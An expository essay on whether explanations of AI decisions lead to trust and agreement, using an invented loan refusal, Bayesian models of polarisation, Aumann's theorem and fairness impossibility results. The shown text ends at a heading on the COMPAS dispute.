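# Whether explaining AI decisions is enough to produce agreement and trust

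## What is claimed about explanation, agreement and trust

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science concerned with explaining why an AI system produced a particular output. It is needed because most modern systems learn their rules from data, and those rules are usually too complex for anyone to read. Governments, standards bodies and research funders have asked for explanations, and some laws now require organisations to give them, often in the hope that people who understand a decision will accept it. A more cautious view holds that people will not accept a decision without an explanation but may still reject it after getting one, chiefly because they start from different beliefs. Whether that view is right depends a good deal on what "acceptance", "trust" and "agreement" mean.

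### A refused loan

In an invented example, Ruth asks her bank for a €10,000 loan. The bank's model estimates a 68% chance that she would repay it. The bank lends only at 75% or above, so it turns her down and sends her two explanations.

One is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input a number for how far it pushed the output up or down:

| Input | Effect on the estimate (percentage points) |
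|---|---|
| Starting point: the average applicant | 80 |
| Debts of €12,800 on an income of €32,000 | −9 |
| Two late payments in the past year | −6 |
| Eight months at her current address | −3 |
| Six years in the same job | +4 |
| No earlier default | +2 |
| Ruth's estimate | 68 |

The figures in the column add up, as they do with SHAP, one of the two common attribution methods. SHAP divides the difference between the model's average output and its output for this applicant among the inputs. Each input's share is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every order in which the inputs could be added. LIME, the other common method, makes many slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs them through the model and fits a simple formula to the results.

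The other explanation is a *counterfactual*, which describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. If Ruth had owed €8,000 instead of €12,800, and nothing else had been different, the estimate would have reached 75% and the bank would have lent to her. Ferrario and Loi (2022) point out in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* that such an explanation can serve as advice to someone refused credit. It is also selective, since the bank chose not to mention that a clean payment record and a longer stay at her address might have got Ruth the loan too.

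Both explanations could be wrong about the model. Many methods build a simpler model that imitates the original, and Atf and Lewis, who study trust in AI at Ontario Tech University, warn that the simpler model can match the original's predictions without reflecting its computations. Ruth's letter might then give her debts as the reason when the original model relied mostly on her postcode. An explanation is called *faithful* if it reports what really drove the output, and Ruth has no way to check whether hers does.

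Explanation is easily confused with *transparency*, which is openness about a system's existence, data, design and rules, whether or not anyone understands them. Suppose the bank published its whole model, a decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions) with a thousand branching points. Ruth could inspect all of it and still understand little more than before. Ferrario and Loi doubt that a tree of that size is any easier to interpret than other models. Sokol and Flach (2021), in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, make the same distinction. They hold that transparency and explainability both reduce opacity, but only explainability leads to understanding. Since understanding depends on what the audience already knows, *explainability* is always relative to an audience. The definition therefore includes the recipient's background, although Sokol and Flach have knowledge and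 experience in mind more than conviction.

It also matters who receives the explanation. The loan officer who works with the model is a *user*. She sees hundreds of estimates, can learn where the model tends to go wrong, and loses little when it turns an applicant down. Ruth is an *affected person*. She sees only the estimate about herself, and she knows things about her own life that the model has no data on. Her opinion of the process may also depend on whether the decision went her way, which psychologists call *outcome favourability*. Evidence about loan officers, doctors or intelligence analysts therefore doesn't automatically carry over to Ruth.

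### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a system or an institution when something is at stake. *Trustworthiness* is whether the system or institution deserves that trust. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025), a review across several disciplines, reports that philosophy and psychology agree that trust is an attitude and trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted. It adds that both depend on context, so Ruth might trust her bank with her savings but not trust its judgement of her. People sometimes trust what deserves little trust and withhold it from what deserves a lot, as *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) notes. An explanation that increases trust is therefore not necessarily a success, since it does Ruth a disservice if it persuades her to trust a bad model.

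*Reliance* means acting on a system's output and, unlike trust, it can be observed. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2022) shows how easily researchers confuse the two by comparing two experiments. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Certain explanations raised "trust", defined as the share of cases in which people followed the machine's prediction. In the other, by Cheng and colleagues, people explored an algorithm for university admissions. Showing its inner workings improved comprehension but had no effect on "trust", which was measured by questionnaire. The experiments seem to disagree about whether explanation builds trust, perhaps only because they measured different things.

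One measure of reliance is *weight of advice*, which records how far people move from their own first estimate towards the machine's:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{machine's estimate} - \text{first estimate}}$$

If the loan officer first puts Ruth's chance of repaying at 80%, sees the model's 68% and settles on 74%, the officer's weight of advice is 0.5. That number doesn't show whether she trusts the model. She may be busy or unsure of herself, and Scharowski and colleagues list workload and self-confidence among the factors besides trust that affect reliance. They also cite an experiment in which people rated some automated aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them about equally. Agreement is also hard to interpret when researchers only count how often a person and a machine end up with the same answer. *From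 Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that the person may have held that view anyway, and that people can put high trust in a system just because it agrees with them.

Reliance mostly doesn't describe Ruth's situation, because it is the bank that acts on the estimate, while she lives with the result. She can accept the refusal or fight it. *Acceptance* here means willingness to go along with a decision, whether or not one thinks it is right, and *contestability* means the practical ability to challenge it and have someone reconsider. If Ruth never appeals, she may be content or she may not have found the form, so poor contestability can be mistaken for acceptance.

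### Agreement about what?

*Agreement* means holding the same view as others on a stated question, and a decision like Ruth's raises at least three.

The table and the counterfactual are directly relevant to how the output arose. If the explanation is faithful, Ruth and the loan officer can both conclude that her debts counted most against her, and someone with access to the model could settle any dispute between them about this.

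An attribution contains no evidence about whether the output is accurate. An estimate of 68% means that about 68 of every 100 applicants like Ruth would repay, and checking that requires repayment records. Ruth might reasonably think the figure is too low for her, because both late payments fell in a month she spent in hospital. But she never gets the loan, so she can't prove this by repaying it, and the bank never finds out whether she would have.

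Ruth can accept that the estimate is accurate and still think the decision is unjustified. The bank itself estimated that she would more likely than not have repaid the loan. It refused her because of its 75% cutoff, which it chose and which no line of the table explains. She might also think it unfair to count a recent move against anyone, even if moving predicts default well.

Increasing agreement on one of these questions can increase disagreement on another. Before the letter arrived, Ruth didn't dispute the bank's use of addresses because she didn't know they counted. The explanation led her to agree with the bank about how the model works, but it also gave her a new reason to think the decision was wrong. A study's finding of "more agreement after explanation" is therefore hard to interpret unless the study specifies which question people agreed on.

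### The two halves of the claim

Sokol and Flach write that predictive power might make an AI system useful but "its explainability determines its acceptability". Durán and Jongsma make a more cautious claim about medicine, that transparency is "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black-box algorithm is reliable. They also write that more transparency is not always necessary. Ferrario and Loi find the two statements confusing together and think the second is better supported.

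They themselves argue that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify a doctor supervising a medical AI less closely. They define trusting something as relying on it without checking up on it, because one believes it trustworthy. A doctor who studies an explanation to see whether a suspicious output is a mistake is checking up on the AI. The explanation may well make the doctor and the AI more reliable as a pair, and patients may then have grounds to trust the pair, but it gives the doctor no grounds to supervise the AI less. So whether an explanation justifies trust can depend on who is trusting whom, even for a single system.

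The claim that explanation is necessary, if it is about how people behave, predicts that people will not accept decisions that are not explained to them. People with something at stake who willingly accept unexplained decisions would be evidence against it. They might do so because the system has a good record or because they already trust the institution behind it. Their acceptance has to be willing, since Ruth might put up with a refusal only because no other bank will see her. A finding that explanations help would not show that they are necessary. If acceptance rose from 50% without an explanation to 60% with one, explanation would have been useful, but half the people would have accepted the decision without it.

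The claim can also be read morally, to mean that people *should* not have to accept unexplained decisions. A survey could not refute this, but an argument might, for instance by showing that a tested record of accuracy gives people enough reason to accept such decisions.

The claim that explanation is not enough has the opposite problem: taken literally, it is true if just one person understands an explanation and still rejects the decision, and such people are not hard to find. For trust alone, Atf and Lewis cite numerous studies in which explanations left trust unchanged or lowered it. The version worth testing is that such rejection is common and that a good part of it is caused by *prior beliefs*, which are what people thought about the matter, the system or its owner before they saw the explanation.

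Researchers could test that version of the claim by showing one faithful explanation to people with opposed beliefs and confirming that everyone understood it. If their views of the decision ended up close together, the claim would fail. Prior belief would look like a minor obstacle, and most refusals in practice would probably be due to bad explanations. If the groups instead moved further apart (*polarisation*), that would be about the strongest support the claim could get. The usually suspected cause of polarisation is *confirmation bias*, the habit of giving more weight to evidence that fits one's prior belief, but people can also diverge for other reasons.

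Such a test is informative because it checks whether people understood the explanation. Atf and Lewis consider several reasons why explanations so often fail to raise trust, and opposed beliefs are only one of them. The explanations may be too technical or seem manipulative, or people may distrust any explanation an AI system offers. Clearer writing might fix the technical problem, but it would do little for someone who understood the explanation and distrusted the bank's motives.

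### Where the hope came from

Much of the field's present shape comes from a research programme that DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced in August 2016 and ran from 2017 to 2021. The call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), sought techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. It claimed that explainable AI would be "essential if users are to" do any of this. DARPA wanted users to see a system's weaknesses as well as its strengths, so appropriate trust would sometimes mean less trust. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), written by participants in the programme, described how challenging it had proved to get people to accept and trust AI at all.

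The civilian counterpart came from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. The OECD says its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) "aims to foster innovation and trust in AI", and one of its five principles is transparency and explainability. In an earlier wording of that principle, the OECD asked the organisations behind AI systems "to enable those affected by an AI system to understand the outcome" and those harmed by it to challenge it. In 2024 the OECD added the words "where feasible and useful" to qualify the information meant to help people understand. Weeks after the OECD adopted the original Recommendation, ministers of the G20 (2019), the group of large economies, endorsed principles drawn from it "to foster public trust and confidence in AI technologies". Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the right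 to privacy, has also written that transparency and explainability help to build trust.

The OECD was thinking of people like Ruth, and DARPA of people like the loan officer. DARPA's typical user was an intelligence analyst wondering why an algorithm had flagged some activity for investigation. Neither body quite promised that explanation would bring agreement. In its commentary, *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, the OECD mentions measures to "increase acceptance and trust", but these are public discussion and dedicated institutions. Individual explanations are meant to let people understand an outcome and contest it.

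A prospective bidder for DARPA's explainable AI programme asked whether the "goodness" of an explanation depends on what the human "knows and accepts to be true". DARPA answered no in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016). It said that differences in what users knew about the subject were not critical to the programme, and that its evaluations would not compare users with different levels of expertise. An explanation had only to give "an understandable rationale for the machine's decision" and did not have to persuade the user that it was correct.

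## How two people can draw opposite conclusions from one explanation

DARPA asked only that explanations be understandable, so it could leave aside what users already knew and accepted. Anyone who hopes that explanations will lead people to agree has to take that into account. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for generating explanations, starts from the premise that "two people may derive different meanings from the same display", though Zhong did not test this on users. Probability theory makes the premise more exact and shows that two people can end up further apart after reading the same explanation without either having made a mistake.

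### One letter, two readers

Suppose Ruth shows the bank's letter to two friends, Anna and Ben, and asks whether the bank's system is fair. Here "fair" means that the system doesn't mark people down for their ethnicity, either directly or through something that stands in for it, so the question is one of fact. Before reading the letter, Anna puts the probability that the system is fair at 0.7, and Ben puts it at 0.3.

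Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, determines how far the letter should move them. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

$$\frac{P(\text{fair} \mid \text{letter})}{P(\text{unfair} \mid \text{letter})} = \frac{P(\text{letter} \mid \text{fair})}{P(\text{letter} \mid \text{unfair})} \times \frac{P(\text{fair})}{P(\text{unfair})}$$

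The fraction on the far right is the reader's odds before seeing the letter. The one next to it is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more likely the reader thinks a fair system is to produce such a letter than an unfair system is. The reader's belief that the system is fair rises if the ratio is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

If Anna and Ben both consider the letter twice as likely to come from a fair system as from an unfair one, Anna's odds that the system is fair double from 2.33 to 4.67, a probability of 0.82. Ben's double from 0.43 to 0.86, a probability of 0.46. Both now think better of the bank, but the gap between their probabilities has only shrunk from 0.40 to 0.36, and Ben still thinks the system is more likely unfair than fair. A researcher who measured average opinion would call the letter a success, even though Anna and Ben would still give opposite answers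 if asked whether the system is fair.

Ten independent letters, each read in the same way, would multiply the odds by 1,024 (a factor of 2 for each letter) and bring both friends above 0.99, so enough explanation could produce agreement. But Ruth gets only one letter, and ten letters that the same software wrote about the same model wouldn't be independent, since any fault in one would probably recur in the rest.

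If Ben instead considers the letter three times as likely to come from an unfair system, he and Anna move in opposite directions. Anna still considers it twice as likely to come from a fair system, so her probability that the system is fair rises to 0.82 as before, while Ben's falls to 0.125.

| | Anna | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the letter | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| One letter, both read it as 2 to 1 for fairness | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.36 |
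| Ten independent letters, both read each as 2 to 1 for fairness | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | under 0.01 |
| One letter, Anna reads it as 2 to 1 for fairness, Ben as 3 to 1 against | 0.82 | 0.125 | 0.70 |

In this case, more explanation increases their disagreement. After reading ten letters in these two ways, Anna would be practically certain that the system is fair, and Ben would be practically certain that it isn't.

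### Where the two readings come from

Ben may know something that Anna doesn't. Ruth's letter lists her eight months at her current address as a factor against her. If Ben knows that families from one ethnic minority in the town mostly rent on short leases, he will see length of stay as a stand-in for ethnicity. He might expect letters from 60% of unfair systems and 20% of fair ones to list length of stay, which gives his ratio of 3 to 1 against the system being fair. Anna has never heard about the leases, so she sees an ordinary list of debts and late payments.

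Or Ben may distrust the bank that wrote the explanation. A bank with something to hide has more reason to write its letters carefully, so he might think a smooth, harmless-looking explanation is more typical of an unfair bank than a fair one. In that case, a better-written letter would lower his opinion of the bank further.

*Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) works out when two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. In one of its examples, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice concludes that Smith is the better player because she thinks Smith has the white pieces, while Bob concludes that Jones is better because he thinks Jones has them. They agree about the position and about what good chess looks like, but the board doesn't show who is playing white.

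Their formal result is stricter, since it lets two people differ only in their prior beliefs. Both must accept the same account of how the evidence arises, with the same probabilities. If the evidence depends only on the disputed hypothesis, they always change their beliefs in the same direction, as Anna and Ben did when both read the letter as 2 to 1 for fairness. If another factor also affects the evidence, their beliefs can change in opposite directions. For instance, a high cholesterol reading might suggest one disease in a patient with low blood sugar and another in a patient with high blood sugar. Two doctors who disagree about the patient's blood sugar can then each become surer of a different diagnosis after seeing the same reading.

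To find out whether such cases are unusual, Jern and colleagues randomly generated problems of this kind, 20,000 at a time, and counted how often two simulated reasoners moved further apart. The reasoners did so in roughly 5% to 12% of problems, depending on the type. These figures show that this can happen without carefully chosen numbers, but they can't be used to estimate how often it happens to people reading letters from banks, because randomly generated problems aren't a sample of real ones.

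People seem to reason like this some of the time. In an online experiment with 417 participants, Jern and colleagues showed people how common four diseases were, asked which of two classes of disease a patient had, and then presented two contradictory test results. For some participants, one result indicated a common disease of the class they favoured and the other a rare disease of the opposite class. The result indicating the rare disease was probably false, so these participants should have become surer of their first answer. Of those reminded that both tests couldn't be right, 43% did, compared with 22% in a control group for whom the results should have cancelled out. Without the reminder, the most common response was to become less sure.

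This excuse for Ben also has a limit, because someone who follows Bayes' rule can't expect, before opening the letter, to come away more suspicious. Ben's own figures give a 48% chance that the letter will mention length of stay, which would take him down to 0.125, and a 52% chance that it won't, which would take him up to 0.46. The average, weighted by those chances, is the 0.30 he started from. Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, raises this as a general objection to explanations like that of Jern and colleagues. People can often predict which way their own opinions will shift, and on the standard Bayesian assumptions such predictable polarisation is irrational, whatever their background beliefs. Dorst still thinks it can be rational, but only when the evidence is ambiguous, so that the right response to it isn't obvious.

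This suggests asking Ben beforehand what kind of letter would improve his opinion of the bank. If he says "one that doesn't count addresses" and means it, he is weighing evidence. If no letter could improve his opinion, then the letter's contents aren't what lowers it afterwards.

### When the explainer's reliability is in doubt

Ben started out with knowledge or suspicions that Anna lacked. But two people can also read an explanation differently only because their prior beliefs differ, if they are unsure how reliable the explainer is.

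Suppose the letter includes an assurance that ethnicity played no part in the decision. Anna and Ben hold the same view of the bank's explanations. They think there is a 50% chance that the explanations are reliable, in which case the assurance appears only if it is true, and always then. Otherwise the explanations are empty, and the assurance appears half the time whatever the truth is. The probability of seeing it is then

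$$\begin{aligned}
\text{if the system is fair:}\quad & 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75\\
\text{if the system is unfair:}\quad & 0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25
\end{aligned}$$

For both Anna and Ben, the assurance is therefore three times as likely if the system is fair as if it is unfair. It raises Anna's belief that the system is fair from 0.70 to 0.875, and Ben's from 0.30 to 0.56.

However, their opinions of the explainer move in opposite directions. Anna thought a reliable explainer had a 70% chance of sending this assurance and an empty one had a 50% chance, so receiving it slightly raises her confidence that the bank's explanations are reliable, from 0.50 to 0.58. Ben thought a reliable explainer had only a 30% chance of sending it. The message surprised him, and he responds partly by trusting the source less, lowering his estimate of its reliability to 0.375.

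This affects how they read the bank's later letters. If a second letter gives an assurance on an unrelated point, Anna will treat it as 3.8 to 1 evidence in the bank's favor and Ben as only 2.2 to 1, although they began with identical views of the explainer. Ben still moves toward the bank's position each time. The assurance would lower his belief in the system's fairness only if he thought the bank's letters were misleading, not just uninformative.

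Jern and colleagues use a similar model to reinterpret a well-known experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty both became more convinced after reading the same two conflicting studies. Alice, for example, might be 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime but think there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. Bob is just as sure that it doesn't, and just as doubtful that most experts agree with him. Both assume that researchers who are wrong as a group tend to produce biased studies, so each can attribute the unwelcome study to bias. With the probabilities Jern and colleagues chose, Alice's belief in deterrence rises from 0.80 to about 0.88, and Bob's falls from 0.20 to about 0.12. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the participants reasoned this way, only that the experiment can't rule it out.

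### Why an agreement theorem doesn't help

Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) appears to rule out such disagreement. It proves that if two people have the same prior beliefs, and their *posteriors* (their beliefs after seeing the evidence) for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors must be equal. Common knowledge requires more than both people knowing each other's posteriors. Each must also know that the other knows them, and so on without end.

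Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin of unknown bias. Two people who consider every degree of bias equally likely each toss the coin once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these estimates, each can work out what the other saw, and both settle on 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other has made, agreement takes longer, because 2/3 could come from a single head or from three heads in four tosses. But as long as they keep exchanging revised estimates, they will end up with the same one without having to give each other any reasons.

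Anna and Ben probably don't meet the first condition, a common prior. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people with exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. If he was right, the gap between 0.7 and 0.3 must come from Anna and Ben's different experiences, and in principle they could close it by talking. Ben could start by telling Anna about the leases. Aumann was less sure. He pointed out that people who respect each other's opinions do "disagree heartily" about probabilities, which might count against Harsanyi's view, though he added that such people may also suspect each other of systematic bias.

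The second condition fails more clearly between Ruth and her bank. The bank sends her a letter but never learns what she thinks, and it doesn't tell her how likely it thinks its system is to be fair. Even if they exchanged these estimates, Aumann notes that this would make their posteriors common knowledge only if they "trust each other". In this theorem, trust must come before agreement, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use explanations to produce both.

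### Disagreement that outlasts the evidence

Prior beliefs can matter less and less as evidence accumulates, as they did when the ten letters brought both friends above 0.99. But that depended on Anna and Ben both taking for granted what a letter means. In *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006) showed that if people are unsure what the evidence means, even an unlimited amount of shared evidence may not bring them to agree.

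Simple numbers illustrate their argument. Suppose Anna and Ben can read an endless supply of the bank's letters, each of which looks either favourable or unfavourable to the bank. They both think a fair system would most likely produce 70% favourable letters and an unfair one 30%. But they allow a 10% chance that a fair system has clumsy letter-writers and produces only 30%, and a 10% chance that an unfair system has skilful ones and produces 70%. After many thousands of letters, they can see that the share is 70%. That share is nine times as likely if the system is fair (0.9 against 0.1), so Anna ends up 95% confident that the system is fair and Ben 79%. Reading more letters won't change either figure.

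The gap can also grow. If Ben puts the chance that an unfair bank has skilful letter-writers at 60% instead of 10%, the 70% share is only one and a half times as likely under a fair system as under an unfair one, and he ends at 0.39. He and Anna began 0.40 apart and finish 0.56 apart, even though they read the same unlimited number of letters. Acemoglu and colleagues proved that when two people differ enough in how they interpret evidence, some starting beliefs guarantee that their disagreement will grow, whatever the evidence is.

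Two people are guaranteed to agree if both are certain that the evidence points the right way more often than the wrong way, even if they disagree about how much more often. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes the usual assumption, that people know for certain how the evidence comes about, as a "dogmatic belief". The classical results on agreement therefore rely on people having no doubts about what evidence means, and it is strange to expect that of someone reading a company's rejection letter.

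Surprisingly little doubt about what the evidence means can keep two people from agreeing, according to *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016), the published version of the work. Suppose Anna is almost sure that the share of favourable letters will be 70% if the system is fair and 30% if it isn't, while Ben is almost sure that it will be 75% or 25%. Each allows a tiny chance that the letters carry no information. If the share is 70%, Anna concludes that the system is fair. Ben had ruled that figure out unless the letters were worthless, so he decides they are worthless and his belief stays at 0.30. If the share is 75%, Ben concludes that the system is fair and Anna's belief doesn't change. Both can foresee this, so before reading any letters, each is nearly certain that they will learn the truth and that the other won't.

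Tiny doubts prevent agreement if the probability a person assigns to a surprising share falls slowly with distance from the expected share. If it falls very quickly, as in a normal distribution (the bell curve), people still agree.

The 2016 paper also argues that more favourable evidence can make people less convinced. A university president who hears that a journal publishes only exceptional work will be impressed by a candidate with three papers in it, and more impressed by one with five. But if a candidate has 2,000, she will start to doubt what she heard about the journal. People may likewise come to doubt a bank whose letters never contain anything unflattering.

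These results concern the very long run, after more letters than anyone would read. Acemoglu and colleagues also proved that if the doubts are small enough, two people's beliefs will come very close together and stay close for a long time before drifting apart again. For people with only slight doubts about what explanations mean, that middle period is probably the only one that matters, and the classical expectation of agreement is accurate enough during it. In practice, only large doubts, like Ben's 60%, could keep Ruth and her bank from agreeing.

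### How people read an AI system's explanation

All these models assume that the listener understands the explanation. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) shows that explanation can fail even between honest, rational people who want it to succeed. The paper models explaining as a search in which the explainer has to find a concept the listener also knows and connect it to the new idea. In the simplest version, where every concept connects to every other, the average number of attempts is the number of concepts the explainer knows divided by one more than the number they share. An expert with 100 concepts who shares four of them with the listener needs 20 attempts on average, and one who shares only one needs 50. Since every attempt takes time, it can be rational for both to give up. The listener must then either trust the expert or do without the knowledge.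 The paper assumes that the listener accepts any connection the explainer finds, so these failures don't come from prior disagreement.

*A Psychological Theory of Explainability* (Yang, Folke and Shafto, 2022), which DARPA helped fund, examines how people interpret an AI system's explanations. It deals with *saliency maps*, feature attributions that highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the system's answer. The user's prior beliefs are central to the theory, which holds that people expect an AI system to decide as they would themselves, and that they interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given.

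Yang and colleagues turn this into a calculation with Bayes' rule. Suppose a person has to guess whether an AI system labelled a picture "toaster" or "quill". The prior is the person's guess without any explanation, which according to the theory will mostly follow what the person sees in the picture. Next, the person imagines which parts of the picture she would highlight to justify "toaster", and which parts to justify "quill". She then compares the system's saliency map with each of the two imagined ones. The more closely it resembles the one for "quill", the more likely she thinks it is that the system answered "quill". In the model, the likelihood of a saliency map $e$ given a label $c$ is

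$$p(e \mid c) = \lambda \, e^{-\lambda\,(1 - \text{similarity})}$$

where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the highlighted areas overlap. The number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the two maps become less alike, and it is the only number that the researchers had to fit to their data. To take invented figures, if λ is 5 and the map has a similarity of 0.8 to the imagined map for "quill" and 0.3 to the one for "toaster", the likelihood ratio is about 12 to 1 for "quill". Someone who started out 80% sure of "toaster" would end up about 75% sure of "quill".

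The researchers registered six hypotheses and their methods of analysis before collecting data. They used 89 images, of which the AI system had labelled 30 correctly and 59 wrongly. For each image, participants chose which of two labels they thought the system had given. A control group of 41 people saw only the images, and 46 others also saw saliency maps. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people drew the regions they considered important for the correct label or for the alternative. The researchers took the prior from the control group's answers and the imagined maps from the drawings to predict the answers of the people who had seen the system's maps.

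The results supported all six hypotheses. Without explanations, people expected the system to be right 73% of the time, although it was right on only a third of the images, which fits the idea that they assumed it saw what they saw. When the system was wrong, saliency maps raised the share of people who correctly predicted its answer from about 33% to 47%. When it was right, they lowered the share slightly, from about 86% to 83%. The explanation made people's predictions worse on 33 of the 89 images. The model did better than one that used only the prior, and better than two versions with a less natural measure of similarity or a different curve. Across images, its predictions correlated with people's answers at 0.86, although this last analysis wasn't preregistered.

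The researchers departed from their registered plan once. Their rule for leaving out careless participants in the drawing task would have excluded 82% of one group and 65% of the other, so they relaxed it. Applying the original rule gave much the same results.

If the theory also holds for loans, it offers another reason why Anna and Ben might read Ruth's letter differently. Anna might herself have cited a recent move as a reason for caution, so the lender seems sensible to her, whereas Ben would never have cited it. But the experiment doesn't establish this, because Yang and colleagues averaged the priors and the drawings over whole groups. They tested how a typical person reads an explanation, not whether two people with different expectations read the same one differently. They also note that the theory still needs testing on explanations of tables and text, which is the kind Ruth received.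 Their participants only had to predict the system's answer, not judge whether it was fair, and none of them had been refused anything.

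## Why understanding a decision differs from finding it justified

Anna and Ben were arguing about a question of fact, because "fair" meant only that the bank's system didn't mark people down for their ethnicity. Suppose they settle it and agree on how the model works, how often it is right and how it treats every group in the town. They could still disagree about whether the bank should use it, because an explanation gives the causes of a decision, while a justification gives reasons for letting it stand.

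### Causes and good reasons

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) takes this distinction from the philosophy of action. A *motivating* reason is whatever moved someone to act, and a *normative* reason is something that counts in favour of the act. In the paper's example, John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease, so he donates blood because he knows the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result. His reason fully explains the donation but doesn't justify it, since he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

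They also imagine a simple, transparent algorithm that ranks patients who need an organ. It weighs all the right factors, but it also cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Anyone could understand this algorithm fully, and understanding it would make people trust it less.

To judge whether a decision was justified, people need a premise about what is acceptable as well as an explanation. Ruth's table lists her debts and late payments, but nobody can conclude from those figures alone that the bank was right or wrong to refuse her. They also need a principle such as "a lender may turn away anyone with less than a 75% chance of repaying". Practically everyone would apply the same principle in the sports car case. Disagreement lasts longer when people apply different but reasonable principles.

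### Two standards that cannot both be met

Suppose a court uses a system that flags defendants it predicts will reoffend. The system assesses two groups of 1,000 defendants each. In group A, 500 will reoffend, and in group B, 200 will. In each group, the system flags 80% of the future reoffenders, and 80% of its flags are right. Here, "innocent" means that a defendant won't reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
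|---|---|---|
| Future reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Innocent people | 500 | 800 |
| Reoffenders flagged (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| All people flagged (80% of them rightly) | 500 | 200 |
| Innocent people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of innocent people flagged | 20% | 5% |

A defender and a critic of the system can both be right without overlooking anything in the table. The defender can point out that flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups and that the system misses the same share of reoffenders in each. The critic's objection is that among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to be flagged as those in group B.

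Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the formula behind these numbers. Let $p$ be the share of a group who will reoffend, PPV (positive predictive value) the share of flags that are right, FNR (false negative rate) the share of reoffenders the system misses, and FPR (false positive rate) the share of innocent people it flags. In a group of $n$ people, the system rightly flags $pn(1-\text{FNR})$. For every right flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of innocent people flagged, and dividing by the $(1-p)n$ innocent people in the group gives

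$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

For the two groups, that is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & \frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 0.8 = 0.20\\
\text{B:}\quad & \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.2}{0.8} \times 0.8 = 0.05
\end{aligned}$$

A system's flags may be equally reliable for each group, and it may detect the same share of reoffenders in each. But if the groups reoffend at different rates and some flags are wrong, the system must wrongly flag different shares of the people who don't reoffend.

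The court could equalise those error rates, but it would have to give up something else. To flag only 5% of the innocent people in group A with 80% of flags still right, it would have to catch only 20% of that group's reoffenders instead of 80%. Or it could flag more people in group B until 20% of the innocent people there were flagged too. If it still caught 80% of that group's reoffenders, only half of the group's flags would be right. Chouldechova thinks that letting flags be less reliable for one group than the other may be the best course in some cases.

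Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for systems that give each person a probability instead of a yes-or-no flag. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration within groups:* among the people in each group who get a score of, say, 30%, 30% turn out to be reoffenders.
- *Balance for the negative class:* innocent people have the same average score in both groups.
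- *Balance for the positive class:* reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.

A system can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if both groups reoffend at the same rate. The reason takes only a few lines. Let $x$ be the average score of a group's innocent people and $y$ that of its reoffenders. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to $p$, so

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y = p, \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \frac{x}{1-y} = \frac{p}{1-p} \quad\text{if } y < 1$$

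If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, then $p$ must be the same as well, unless prediction is perfect, with $y$ equal to 1 and $x$ equal to 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a system can come close to meeting all three conditions only if $p$ is nearly the same in both groups or prediction is nearly perfect. Outside the two exceptions, they write, any way of assigning risk scores is open to "natural criticisms on the grounds of bias". The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

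How much the gap matters depends on what the court does with a flag. If each flag leads to 100 extra days in jail, innocent people in group A spend an average of 20 extra days in jail and those in group B spend 5. Chouldechova notes that some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, and there a flag may be a benefit. A full explanation of how the system calculated a score would be the same in both situations.

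### The COMPAS dispute

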